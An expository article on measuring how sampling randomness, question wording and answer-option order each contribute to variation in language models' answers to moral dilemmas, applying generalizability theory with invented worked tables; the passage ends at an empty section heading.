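# Separating sampling, wording and order effects in language models' moral verdicts

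## Why the same moral question gets different answers from one model

A large language model, the kind of program behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text by continuing the words it is given. Many people ask these assistants for moral advice, and researchers survey them on moral questions much as pollsters survey the public. A typical finding is that a certain model favours honesty over loyalty to a friend. Such findings are based on counts of answers, and the answers vary. The same model may answer the same question differently on a second try because the software picks its words partly at random, because the researchers phrased the question another way, or because they listed the answer options in another order. Unless researchers separate these causes, they cannot tell how much of a survey's result reflects the model and how much reflects the way they asked.

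### What researchers send and what they record

A prompt is all the text a model receives in one call. For a moral question, it usually contains a dilemma, an instruction and some answer options. The model returns text, which researchers convert into a verdict, the answer they record for that call. The verdict is usually one of two options.

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, each with a description and two possible actions. In one, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks her child to help her die, and the child can refuse or assist. The researchers used three response forms: the model had to reply with A or B, repeat the preferred action word for word, or say yes or no when asked if it preferred one action over the other. They used both orders of the two actions with each form, which makes six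 prompts per scenario.

The rules for converting a model's text into a verdict can affect the results. Scherrer and colleagues' program checked for an exact match with an allowed answer, then for common variants, then for matching word stems. Some models declined to answer, so the researchers added an instruction that ruled out replies beginning with "I cannot". They dropped replies that still contained no valid choice. If a model never gave a valid reply to a prompt, they recorded 0.5, so a model that always refused that prompt looks the same in the data as one whose answers split evenly.

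In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. Models could give one of five verdicts, from "narrator at fault" to "no verdict". In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two short descriptions of wrongdoing was worse. Two options are enough to explain what follows.

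### From next-token probabilities to a verdict rate

Models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As a teaching page from the University of New Mexico explains, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. After this step, called sampling, the software adds the token to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

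Suppose that after a prompt, the token "A" has probability 0.7 and "B" has 0.3. If a hundred people send that prompt, about seventy will get A and thirty will get B.

Temperature is a setting that reshapes the probabilities before the pick. With only two tokens in play, a probability p at temperature 1 becomes

p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

at temperature T. The 0.7 in the example rises to 0.89 at a temperature of 0.4 and to 0.99 at 0.2, and it falls to 0.60 at a temperature of 2. So a study run at 0.4, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva's was, should find steadier answers than a study of the same model at 1, the value Scherrer and colleagues used, even if nothing else differs.

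In theory, a temperature of zero removes the randomness because the model always picks the most likely token. Vendors disagree on whether this holds in practice. *Temperature*, a documentation page from the AI company Cohere, says that a setting of zero always yields the same output. Anthropic's *Migration guide* for Claude developers says that zero never guaranteed identical outputs. Claude Opus 4.7 and later models reject any temperature other than the default, so researchers who study them cannot avoid sampling.

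It therefore makes sense to measure the verdict rate, which is the probability that a model gives a particular verdict to one exact prompt. Researchers estimate it by making repeated draws and counting the share that gives that verdict. Each draw is an independent call with the same prompt and settings. Scherrer and colleagues made ten draws per prompt for their ambiguous scenarios and five for the clear ones. They cleared the model's context between questions so that earlier answers could not affect later ones, and they logged the time of their queries because a company can change the model behind an interface while a survey is running.

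Ten draws are a small sample. If a model gives a particular verdict with probability 0.7, a set of ten draws contains exactly seven such verdicts only 27 percent of the time. About 15 percent of the time it contains five or fewer, so the verdict has no majority.

Wasson and colleagues avoided this by reading the probabilities of the first token directly. This method works only if the model's owner exposes those probabilities and the answer comes first. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer (Anthropic turns this on by default in Claude Opus 5), and each randomly chosen token in the reasoning can change the verdict. Wasson and colleagues ran all five of their models with reasoning off for this reason. With reasoning on, the practical method is to sample repeated answers to the same question.

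### One dilemma, four prompts

Here is an invented dilemma in two wordings.

> *Wording 1.* Maria learns that her best friend's husband had a brief affair five years ago. The affair is over and the marriage is happy. What should Maria do? Answer with A or B only.

> *Wording 2.* Five years ago a man was briefly unfaithful to his wife. That is over now, and the couple are happy together. Maria, the wife's best friend, has just found out. Which action should Maria take? Reply with a single letter, A or B.

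The options follow the question in one of two orders.

> *Order 1.* (A) Tell the friend. (B) Say nothing.

> *Order 2.* (A) Say nothing. (B) Tell the friend.

A wording is one of several phrasings of a prompt that are meant to keep every morally relevant fact. Wordings may differ in the dilemma, the instruction or, as here, both. Order means which option comes first. Pairing each of two wordings with each of two orders gives four prompts.

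Suppose a researcher sends wording 1 in order 1 and records "tell". She sends exactly the same prompt again and records "say nothing". Only the draw is new, so the draw explains the change. She then tries wording 2, and the verdict again differs from her first one. Either the wording or the new draw could explain this difference. Even if the wording has no effect and both wordings have a verdict rate of 0.7 for "tell", two single calls will disagree 42 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). She can therefore learn very little about the effect of wording from one call per wording. She has to compare verdict rates, which requires many draws of each prompt.

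The same goes for order, but the way answers are recorded can also hide the effect. A model that replies "A" in both orders has given two opposite verdicts, "tell" and then "say nothing". A script that stores the letter instead of the action will record these as perfectly consistent.

Language models' moral verdicts change with sampling, wording and option order. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva sent each unaltered post three times, the three verdicts did not all match in 4 to 13 percent of cases, depending on the model. Retelling the post from another point of view changed more verdicts. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), reversing the order of the options flipped one model's verdict in 14.3 percent of pairs on ambiguous dilemmas from Scherrer and colleagues' survey.

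Unlike the other two sources, wording requires someone to decide that two versions pose the same question. "Unfaithful" is arguably a harsher word than "affair", and wording 2 starts with the husband's conduct while wording 1 starts with Maria. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two reviewers check 100 of their rewritten posts, and both found the core conflict intact in every one. The two researchers still warn that a rewrite can subtly change who seems responsible, how visible someone's intentions are, or how close the reader feels to the people involved, all of which can bear on a moral judgment. Some apparent sensitivity to wording may therefore be a reasonable response to a slightly different case. A change of verdict that comes from swapping the options is much harder to defend, because the order of "tell" and "say nothing" has no bearing on what Maria should do.

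### No answer key

The only correct answer to 17 × 24 is 408. If a model's replies vary, a researcher can score each one, and the wrong replies lower the model's score. Researchers can't score replies about Maria's case this way. As van Nuenen and Sachdeva put it, correctness is undefined in normative judgment, so nobody can dismiss a model's sensitivity to presentation as scatter around a true answer.

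In 687 of Scherrer and colleagues' scenarios, one action was plainly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian rather than accelerating and hitting him. Three annotators judged whether the better action was clearly preferable, and they were unanimous in about 90 percent of cases. A model that gives inconsistent answers about the pedestrian has a defect. The other 680 scenarios are ambiguous by design, and most disputes about a model's values concern cases like those.

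For an ambiguous case, a study can report what the model tends to say. The narrowest such report is the verdict rate for a single prompt, which few readers care about because they want to know what the model says about telling the friend, however someone asks. Researchers therefore average the verdict rate over a stated set of equivalent wordings and orders, and call this average the model's stance. Scherrer and colleagues weighted their six prompts equally. They acknowledged that the weights are a choice, since nobody knows how often real users phrase a question one way or another, and that different weights can lead to different conclusions.

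Researchers dispute whether a model's stance is more than an average. Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over six sets of cases and both orders. Four of the five models then showed a coherent ranking of moral wrongs, but for three of those four, the averaged ranking matched none of the rankings in the separate sets.

### The variance of a yes/no answer

Dividing the variation among draws, wordings and orders requires a measure of it, and the usual one is the variance: the average squared distance of the results from their own mean. Record "tell" as 1 and "say nothing" as 0. If the verdict rate for "tell" is p, the mean is p. A share p of the results lies at distance 1 − p from the mean and a share 1 − p lies at distance p, so the variance is

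p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

Two fresh draws disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), exactly twice the variance, which gives the number an everyday meaning.

| Verdict rate p | Variance p(1 − p) | Chance that two draws disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 42% |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 2% |
| 1 | 0 | 0% |

When a model chooses between two answers, the variance in its verdicts is largest if it gives each answer half the time, and falls to zero as the probability of one answer approaches 1. The variance changes little between probabilities of 0.5 and 0.7, so a model that gives one answer 70% of the time is almost as inconsistent from call to call as one that gives both equally often.

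Variance is convenient because the contributions of independent sources add up, so we can calculate each source's share. For example, two imaginary models could have the same variance on the four prompts about Maria for different reasons. The first has a verdict rate of 0.5 on every prompt, so all its variance comes from the draw. The second always answers "tell" in order 1 and "say nothing" in order 2, so all its variance comes from the order. Both have a stance of 0.5 and, when the verdicts from all four prompts are pooled, a variance of 0.25.

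Scherrer and colleagues found milder versions of both patterns among the small models in their survey, on scenarios where the right action was obvious. Three small OpenAI models gave confident answers that changed with the response form and the order of the options, while small models from Google and BigScience, an open research project, gave uncertain answers that stayed much the same across all six prompts. Generalizability theory, a method from educational and psychological testing, divides the variation among any number of sources at once.

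Anyone who wants to report a model's stance needs to know how much each source contributes to the variation, and how many wordings and draws it takes before the estimate stops changing by amounts that matter. Knowing each source's contribution helps decide where the effort should go. For example, a thousand draws of a single prompt would show that the first imaginary model is undecided but would make the second look completely settled. Reports based on a single format are still common, according to van Nuenen and Sachdeva, so their readers also need to know what conclusions a single prompt can support.

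## How generalizability theory divides the variance

A student whose essay gets 4 out of 6 might have got a 3 with another topic or another rater. Generalizability theory is a set of methods for working out how much of this variation comes from the topics, how much from the raters and how much from the students themselves. Researchers can use the same methods on verdicts, such as those a model gives on Maria's case, with wordings, orders and draws in place of topics and raters.

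### From one error term to several

Examiners long relied on classical test theory, which treats every score as the sum of a true score and a single error term. If the error is large, an examiner cannot tell from it whether to set more essays or hire more raters.

In 1963 the psychologists Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser proposed treating reliability as a question of how well one can generalize from a single observation to the universe of observations that might have been made instead. According to Brennan's *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* (2003), they had worked out the essentials in technical reports by 1961 and then turned them into three articles. Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam brought the work together in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Most researchers date the theory from that book, according to Brennan and Liao's *Generalizability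 Theory References* (2020). Brennan's textbook, *Generalizability Theory* (2001), is a later full treatment.

The 1972 book starts from the observation that people who use a test score rarely care about the particular questions, tester or day. Ideally they would have the person's average over every acceptable combination of questions, testers and days, which the book calls the universe score. Shavelson and Webb (1981), in *Generalizability Theory*, explain that the name changed from "true score" because two investigators may accept different combinations, which gives them different universes and different scores to estimate. A model's stance on a dilemma is a universe score in this sense.

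Shavelson and Webb also describe a study by Gleser and two colleagues, who measured psychiatric impairment in 20 survivors of a disaster. Two interviewers talked to each survivor independently, and two raters scored the interviews. On the anxiety scale, the variance between survivors was 1.84. The variance from interviewers getting different pictures of the same survivor was almost as large, at 1.82, while the variance from raters disagreeing about particular survivors was only 0.27. Classical theory would have combined both kinds of disagreement in a single error term. Separating them shows that extra interviewers would have helped this study a lot and extra raters only a little.

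### Objects, facets and designs

Brennan explains the theory's vocabulary in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory* (1992) with an imaginary investigator, Mary Smith, who wants to measure how well people write. The people she wants to score are her objects of measurement. Essay topics and raters are facets, which Brennan defines as sets of similar conditions of measurement. Smith decides which topics and raters she would accept.

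In a moral survey of one model, the dilemmas are the objects of measurement, and wording, order and draw are facets. In a comparison of several models, the models become the objects and the dilemmas become another facet.

Two facets are crossed if every level of one appears with every level of the other, as in the four prompts about Maria, where each wording appeared in both orders. A facet is nested if each of its levels occurs within only one level of another variable. Draws are nested in prompts, because the third draw of one prompt has no connection to the third draw of another.

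The wording of a moral question can be crossed with the dilemmas or nested in them, depending on which part of the prompt changes. Paraphrases of Maria's story are nested in her dilemma, since nobody can use them to ask about assisted suicide. An instruction such as "Answer with A or B only" works for any dilemma, so researchers can cross it with all of them. If one instruction makes a model more lenient, it can raise the verdict rate on every dilemma, and adding more dilemmas does not remove the error. A slanted paraphrase affects only its own dilemma, and across several hundred dilemmas such slants tend to cancel out. They may not if the researchers apply one style of rewriting throughout. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, for example, retold their posts from other points of view, and point of view is crossed with the posts even though each rewritten sentence is new.

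Researchers also have to decide whether each facet is random or fixed. A facet is random if the levels studied are a sample from many that could have been used instead, and fixed if they are the only levels of interest. With two answer options there are only two orders, so a study that uses both can treat order as fixed. Five options, as in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's survey, can be ordered in 120 ways, and most studies could only sample from these.

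*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats test items and prompt variants as random. It treats temperature and the choice of model as fixed, because researchers usually pick models on purpose and don't want to generalize to models in general. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) had people and language models score essays written in Chinese. They treated the essay tasks and the raters as random, but the two task types, story and email, as fixed.

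Declaring a facet fixed reduces the calculated error. If Smith declared both topics and raters fixed, every repetition of her test would use the same topics and raters, so her error would be zero by definition. Brennan calls this nonsensical, since no measurement is that precise.

A G-study, or generalizability study, estimates how much variance each facet contributes, and these estimates are called variance components. A D-study, or decision study, uses these components to predict the precision of other designs, such as one with more wordings and fewer draws. Brennan recommends a fully crossed G-study with many levels of each facet, because it gives steadier estimates and allows predictions for the widest range of designs.

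### One dilemma worked through

A researcher asks one model whether it is permissible for Maria to say nothing about the affair. The researcher uses four wordings and lists either "permissible" or "not permissible" as the first answer option. The table below uses invented numbers to show how often the model answers "permissible".

| | "Permissible" first | "Not permissible" first | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
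| Wording 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Wording 2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Wording 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wording 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Mean | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.55 |

For now, we assume that these rates are exact, as if she had drawn from each prompt an unlimited number of times, and that the four wordings are the only ones of interest. The model's stance is then 0.55. If she picks one of the eight prompts at random and makes one call, the verdict is "permissible" with probability 0.55, so the verdict's variance is 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475.

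The law of total variance divides this number, the total variance, into the average variance within groups and the variance of the group means. Here each prompt is a group, and its verdict rate is its mean.

**Sampling.** Within a prompt, the variance is p(1 − p). For the eight prompts, reading across each row of the invented table, that gives

(0.09 + 0.21 + 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.24 + 0.25 + 0.09) / 8 = 0.19.

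**Differences between prompts.** The variance of the eight rates around 0.55 has to be the remainder, 0.2475 − 0.19 = 0.0575. A direct calculation confirms it:

(0.35² + 0.15² + 0.25² + 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.15² + 0.05² + 0.45²) / 8 = 0.46 / 8 = 0.0575.

**Wording.** The four wording means lie 0.25, 0.05, −0.05 and −0.25 from 0.55. Their variance is

(0.0625 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0625) / 4 = 0.0325.

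**Order.** The two order means, 0.7 and 0.4, each lie 0.15 from 0.55, so their variance is 0.15² = 0.0225.

**Wording by order.** The interaction is the part of the order effect that depends on the wording. In the invented table, swapping the options moves the rate by 0.2 for wordings 1 and 3 and by 0.4 for wordings 2 and 4. If the wording and order effects only added up, wording 1 with "permissible" first would have a rate of 0.55 + 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.95, but its rate in the table is 0.9. All eight rates differ from their additive predictions by 0.05 in one direction or the other, so the interaction variance is 0.05² = 0.0025.

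| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 0.1900 | 76.8% |
| Wording | 0.0325 | 13.1% |
| Order | 0.0225 | 9.1% |
| Wording by order | 0.0025 | 1.0% |
| Total | 0.2475 | 100% |

These shares apply to single verdicts. Sampling accounts for more than three quarters of the variance, but the researcher can reduce that part as far as she likes by making more draws. The other 0.0575 shrinks only if she adds prompts. Its square root is 0.24, so a randomly chosen prompt typically has a verdict rate about 24 percentage points away from the stance, however many draws she makes.

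Doubling these variances gives the rates at which two verdicts disagree. Two draws from the same prompt disagree 38 percent of the time on average, and two calls that each use a randomly chosen prompt disagree 49.5 percent of the time. A researcher who compared single calls might therefore conclude that changing the prompt hardly matters, even though the verdict rates in the invented table range from 0.1 to 0.9.

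Real studies have counts instead of exact rates. With ten draws per prompt, sampling error would add about 0.19 / 10 = 0.019 to the variance of the observed rates, a third as much as the real differences between the prompts contribute. Researchers have to subtract this before they attribute any variance to wording or order. With few wordings, the subtraction can leave a negative variance estimate. According to Shavelson and Webb, Cronbach and his co-authors suggested replacing negative estimates with zero, though this biases the estimates somewhat.

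With only one draw per prompt, the subtraction is impossible because the wording-by-order interaction and the sampling variance can only be estimated as a sum, 0.1925. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, faced the same limit in a much larger design that crossed transcripts of mathematics lessons, rating criteria, language models and prompting strategies. They had 16 models rate the transcripts and compared the ratings with how much the students had learned. Their statistical model has one error per combination, so its last term mixes the four-way interaction with residual noise.

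The wording component also depends on whether the researcher treats the four wordings as the whole set or as a random sample from a larger pool. If they are the whole set, she divides the sum of their squared deviations by four and gets a variance of 0.13 / 4 = 0.0325. If they are a sample, she divides by three and gets 0.0433. The smaller divisor corrects for the fact that wordings in a sample are, on average, closer to their own mean than to the pool's mean.

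### From one dilemma to many

Now let the survey contain many dilemmas, each put to the model with the same set of instructions and in both orders. The verdict rate for one dilemma, one instruction and one order is

p = μ + D + I + O + DI + DO + IO + DIO.

Here μ is the mean rate over the whole survey. D is the distance of this dilemma's average from μ, and I and O are the shifts that come with the instruction and the order. The terms with two letters are interactions: DI, for instance, is the extra effect this instruction has on this particular dilemma. DIO is whatever remains. A single verdict is then "permissible" with probability p. Because the effects are uncorrelated, the variances add up:

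total variance = σ²(D) + σ²(I) + σ²(O) + σ²(DI) + σ²(DO) + σ²(IO) + σ²(DIO) + average of p(1 − p).

Each σ² is a variance component. Brennan (2003) stresses that the theory requires the effects to be uncorrelated but does not require them to be normally distributed, which helps when the data are zeros and ones.

If the wordings are paraphrases of the dilemmas, each dilemma has its own paraphrases, so the data cannot separate a general effect of wording from an effect specific to one dilemma. In the equation, a single term for wording within dilemmas replaces I and DI, and a single term for wording by order within dilemmas replaces IO and DIO.

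A second invented dilemma makes the difference concrete. Let the four wordings in the invented table differ only in their instructions, and let the researcher use the same instructions to ask whether an employee may pad an expenses claim. Averaged over both orders, the invented rates are:

| Instruction | Maria says nothing | Employee pads claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
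| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.55 | 0.35 |

Maria's silence scores exactly 0.2 higher than the padded claim under every instruction. A single instruction would therefore be enough to rank the two dilemmas correctly, but not to establish how lenient the model is about either.

With nested paraphrases, the ranking could depend on which paraphrases the researcher picked. If the same eight rates belonged to four paraphrases of each story, and the researcher picked one paraphrase per story at random, Maria's silence would rank higher in 11 of the 16 possible pairs, the padded claim would rank higher in 3, and the two would tie in 2.

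### Ranking dilemmas and stating a level

Generalizability theory has two coefficients because an error can spoil a level without spoiling a ranking. Relative error is the error in an object's position compared with the other objects, and it contains only terms that affect the objects differently, such as DI. Absolute error is the whole distance between an observed score and the universe score, so it also contains the shifts that all the objects share, such as I. The coefficients are

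generalizability coefficient = σ²(D) / (σ²(D) + relative error variance)

index of dependability = σ²(D) / (σ²(D) + absolute error variance).

The generalizability coefficient and the index of dependability both run from 0 to 1. The generalizability coefficient suits a comparison, such as "this model judges Maria's silence more leniently than a padded expenses claim". If the claim is about a level, such as that the model finds Maria's silence permissible more often than not, its support depends on the index of dependability.

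In the invented pair of dilemmas, the means of 0.55 and 0.35 give σ²(D) = 0.01. The calculation ignores sampling and assumes that the researcher uses one shared instruction in both orders. The instruction shifts both dilemmas equally, so the relative error is zero and the generalizability coefficient is 1. The absolute error variance is 0.0325, so the index of dependability is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0325), or 0.24. If the four wordings were separate paraphrases of each story, the 0.0325 would also count as relative error, and both coefficients would be 0.24.

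Ranking models works the same way, with models as the objects. An instruction that makes every model equally lenient doesn't change their ranking, but one that affects only some of them can. Gui (2026), in *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions*, cites a study by Wang and colleagues that found this asymmetry in language models used as raters. Across 4,315 essays, the models were good enough at ranking but less reliable at judging whether an essay met a fixed standard.

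A high coefficient is limited evidence of good data because it also depends on choices unrelated to the data's quality. In Brennan's example, Smith's test has three essay topics and two raters, with a generalizability coefficient of 0.74 and an index of dependability of 0.68. A second investigator, Sam Jones, uses the same estimates but treats the three topics as fixed. His generalizability coefficient is 0.88, higher than Smith's because he no longer generalizes to other topics.

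The index also depends on which dilemmas are chosen as objects. A survey that mixes ambiguous dilemmas with obvious ones, as Scherrer and colleagues' does, has a large σ²(D) because verdict rates on the obvious ones are near 0 or 1. If the variance between dilemmas were 0.15 instead of 0.01, the index would be 0.82 instead of 0.24, even with the same wording error of 0.0325 for each dilemma. Pooling the two kinds of dilemma could therefore make a model look dependable on the cases where it is not. Gui recommends calculating the coefficients separately for different kinds of material. In his test of 24 automated scoring set-ups, the index fell from 0.88 for essays with the most predictable vocabulary to 0.84 for those with the least.

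### Probabilities and log-odds

All the calculations so far use the probability scale. The main alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). A rate of 0.5 has log-odds of 0, a rate of 0.9 has 2.2, and a rate of 0.1 has −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so an effect can be the same size at every starting rate, while on the probability scale a rate of 0.95 cannot rise by 0.2.

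The same shift in log-odds moves a rate near one half much further than a rate near 0 or 1. Adding 1 to the log-odds has these effects:

| Starting rate | New rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.73 | +0.23 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | +0.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | +0.06 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | +0.006 |

For a small shift, the rate p changes by about the shift multiplied by p(1 − p). Because p(1 − p) is also the variance of a single verdict, a given small shift from wording or order changes the rate most in the dilemmas with the most sampling variation.

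Whether two effects look equal can depend on the scale. In the invented table, swapping the options lowers the probability by 0.2 for both wording 1 (from 0.9 to 0.7) and wording 3 (from 0.6 to 0.4). In log-odds, the swap lowers wording 1 by 1.35 and wording 3 by only 0.81. Over the whole table, these differences nearly cancel. Wording accounts for 57 percent of the variance between prompts on both scales, order for 39 percent on the probability scale and 38 percent in log-odds, and the interaction for 4 percent on both.

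The choice of scale matters more in a survey with extreme rates. If an instruction adds 1 to the log-odds of every dilemma, there is no interaction on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the same instruction moves an evenly balanced dilemma by 23 percentage points and a near-unanimous one by less than 1, which is an interaction between dilemma and instruction. A researcher might conclude that the model reacts to the instruction mainly in hard cases, even though the instruction shifts the log-odds equally in all of them.

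Messing tried both scales on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. Terms involving the prompt made up 2.7 percent of the variance of the mean score in his main analysis and 6.1 percent in a log-odds version. Differences between questions made up a little over 70 percent on both scales. This suggests that the ranking of the sources is more reliable than the exact size of the small ones. Because MMLU questions have known answers and models get most of them right, these figures may not carry over to moral dilemmas.

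The probability scale is better for describing a stance, because a reader wants to know how often the model gives a verdict. Log-odds suit the question of whether a wording or an order has an equally strong effect on verdicts across different dilemmas. However, if all ten draws give the same verdict, the rate is 0 or 1 and its log-odds are infinite, so researchers have to fit a statistical model to the counts instead of converting each rate.

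### The same division in entropy

Scherrer and colleagues divided the variation in moral verdicts in a similar way in 2023, but measured it with entropy. For a yes/no verdict with rate p, the entropy is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy is 1 bit when the verdicts split evenly and 0 when they are all the same, so it rises and falls with p(1 − p).

They call the stance the marginal action likelihood and each version of the prompt a question form. The entropy of the stance measures all the variation together. To measure the part due to sampling, they calculated the entropy within each question form and took the average. They measured the variation between forms with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average distance, in bits, between each form's verdict rates and the overall rates. Question-form consistency is 1 minus this divergence. With equal weights, the parts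 add up as they do for variance:

entropy of the stance = average entropy within forms + (1 − question-form consistency).

For the invented table, the entropy of the stance is 0.993 bits. The average entropy within the eight prompts is 0.807 bits, which leaves 0.186 bits between prompts and gives a consistency of 0.814. Sampling therefore accounts for 81 percent of the entropy, compared with 77 percent of the variance. The measure does not separate wording effects from order effects in the other 19 percent. Scherrer and colleagues had to read replies to find out why the small OpenAI models were inconsistent.

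Scherrer and colleagues classed a model as inconsistent if its consistency fell below 0.6 and as uncertain if its average entropy within forms exceeded 0.7 bits, which corresponds to a split of about 80 to 20. The consistency threshold is generous, since a model that gave one verdict 85 percent of the time on half the forms and 15 percent of the time on the other half would score 0.61 and pass. The invented model, with rates from 0.1 to 0.9, passes easily. They applied the thresholds to averages over hundreds of scenarios, so a model could pass overall and still reverse its verdict between forms on some scenarios.

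Their findings are now out of date, since all 28 models date from 2023 or earlier. On the obvious scenarios, most models favoured the action that people prefer. On the ambiguous ones, most were uncertain, but seven leaned clearly one way, with splits of about 80 to 20 on average. The seven included GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and a version of Google's PaLM 2. Each model was about as consistent on one set of scenarios as on the other.

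GPT-4, PaLM 2 and two Claude models also agreed with one another on the ambiguous scenarios. Their marginal action likelihoods had pairwise correlations of at least 0.75, but correlations of no more than 0.28 with those of any model in a second cluster, which contained open-source models and two models from AI21. Scherrer and colleagues suspected that training on human preferences had given the four models similar leanings. Correlations measure agreement about order rather than level, so two models can correlate perfectly even if one rated every action 20 points more acceptable.

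### Which wordings belong in the set

Every number in the decomposition depends on which wordings the researcher admits. Researchers usually assume that the wordings are exchangeable, meaning that, apart from the results, there is no reason to expect one wording to give a higher rate than another. The rates can still differ. The 1963 article already allowed for universes of unequal observations, as long as the sample from them is random. In practice, researchers write a few wordings or ask a model to paraphrase, and hope that the result is typical, rather than drawing at random from all possible English sentences. Brennan concedes that the sampling is seldom literally random but defends the assumption as a useful idealization.

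The assumption can be tested by looking for groups among the wordings. Suppose the four wordings in the invented table are paraphrases of Maria's story. Wordings 1 and 2 describe her as "keeping quiet to protect a happy marriage", while wordings 3 and 4 have her "hiding the affair from her best friend". The first pair averages 0.7 and the second 0.4. The difference between the pairs accounts for 0.0225 of the wording variance, and the differences within them for only 0.01. More than two thirds of the apparent sensitivity to wording therefore comes from a single contrast that could have been identified before collecting any data.

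Whether that contrast belongs in the set is a moral question. Someone who thinks "hiding" is just a less kind word for silence will include all four wordings and report a stance of 0.55. Someone who thinks it implies deceit, and that deceit matters morally, will see two different cases. She might report a stance of 0.7 on keeping quiet, or 0.4 on hiding the affair, each with a wording variance of 0.01. The three reports differ on whether the model rates Maria's silence as permissible, although all of them use the same verdicts and correct arithmetic. Brennan's general point about Smith is that another investigator may have little interest in her universe. That does not make it invalid, but others must read her definitions closely.

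Messing proposes stricter rules for a prompt set. The variants must keep the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method constant. One of his five MMLU prompts changed the answer format by leaving out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies ran on until the software cut them off. He excluded that prompt, and accuracy on the other four ranged only from 83.9 to 85.3 percent. If he had kept it and marked the truncated replies wrong, the share of the variance due to the choice of prompt would have been 70 percent instead of 2.7.

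Under these rules, Scherrer and colleagues' question forms would not make up a single set, because they differ in response form. Their consistency measure therefore mixes sensitivity to phrasing with sensitivity to how the model has to answer. One could reply that users ask in all these ways, and that a stance which holds only for lettered options is of little use. Both positions are reasonable, and researchers can accommodate them by treating response form as a separate, fixed facet and reporting both a stance for each form and an average over all of them.

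Strict rules can also be misused, because a researcher who excludes wordings after seeing the results can make almost any model look steady. In the invented table, dropping wording 4 cuts the wording variance from 0.0325 to 0.0156 and raises the stance to 0.63, while dropping wording 1 lowers the stance to 0.47. To guard against this, she can fix the rules beforehand, have people who have not seen the verdicts check the wordings, and report how the stance changes when she leaves out each wording in turn.

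The weights also need to be chosen carefully, because they affect the stance. If 70 percent of users wrote something like wording 1 and 10 percent used each of the others, the stance in the invented table would be 0.70 instead of 0.55. If researchers publish the wordings, the weights and the verdict rate for each prompt, readers who make different assumptions about how users write, or about what counts as the same question, can recalculate the stance.

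## How much verdicts vary when nothing in the prompt changes

A reader who recalculates a stance from published verdict rates needs to know how far off each rate could be. That depends mainly on how many draws the rate was calculated from.

### The standard error of a verdict rate

Record each of R draws from one prompt as 1 or 0. Each draw has variance p(1 − p), and because the draws are independent, their sum has variance Rp(1 − p). The estimated rate is that sum divided by R, and dividing a quantity by R divides its variance by R². This leaves a variance of p(1 − p)/R, and its square root is the standard error:

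SE = √(p(1 − p)/R).

If R is large, about 95 percent of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate. For a margin of 5 percentage points at p = 0.5, solving 1.96 × 0.5/√R = 0.05 gives R = 384.2, so the researcher needs 385 draws.

| Draws | 95% margin at p = 0.5 | 95% margin at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | ±31 points | ±19 points |
| 100 | ±10 points | ±6 points |
| 385 | ±5 points | ±3 points |
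| 9,604 | ±1 point | ±0.6 points |

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) made 100 draws of each ambiguous version of the dilemmas they gave to AI agents. This leaves a standard error of up to 0.05 on each rate, which they subtract before comparing paraphrases. Halving that error would take four times as many draws.

The formula is unreliable for small samples and for rates near 0 or 100 percent. With ten draws and p = 0.9, the upper end of the interval is above 100 percent. If all ten draws agree, the estimated standard error is zero, as if the verdict were certain, but a model that gives the other verdict a quarter of the time would still produce ten identical verdicts in about 6 percent of sets of ten.

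### What a majority vote hides

A researcher may make a few draws and keep only the most frequent verdict. In the invented table, wording 3 with "permissible" first has a verdict rate of 0.6. The majority of five draws is "not permissible" if no more than two of them are "permissible", which has probability

0.4⁵ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ = 0.317.

The majority of five draws goes against the model's more likely verdict about 32 percent of the time. This falls to 25 percent with eleven draws and 15 percent with twenty-five. Two sets of five draws from this prompt have different majorities 43 percent of the time, only slightly less than the 48 percent for two single draws. A researcher who compares majority votes between two wordings could easily see a reversal caused by sampling alone.

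With enough draws, the majority verdict is almost always the answer the model is more likely to give, but it doesn't show how much more likely. The majority verdict is "permissible" whether the model gives that answer at a rate of 0.6 or 0.99. Someone who asks once gets the opposite answer 40 percent of the time in the first case and 1 percent in the second. Publishing the counts avoids this problem and requires no extra draws.

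### Two noise floors

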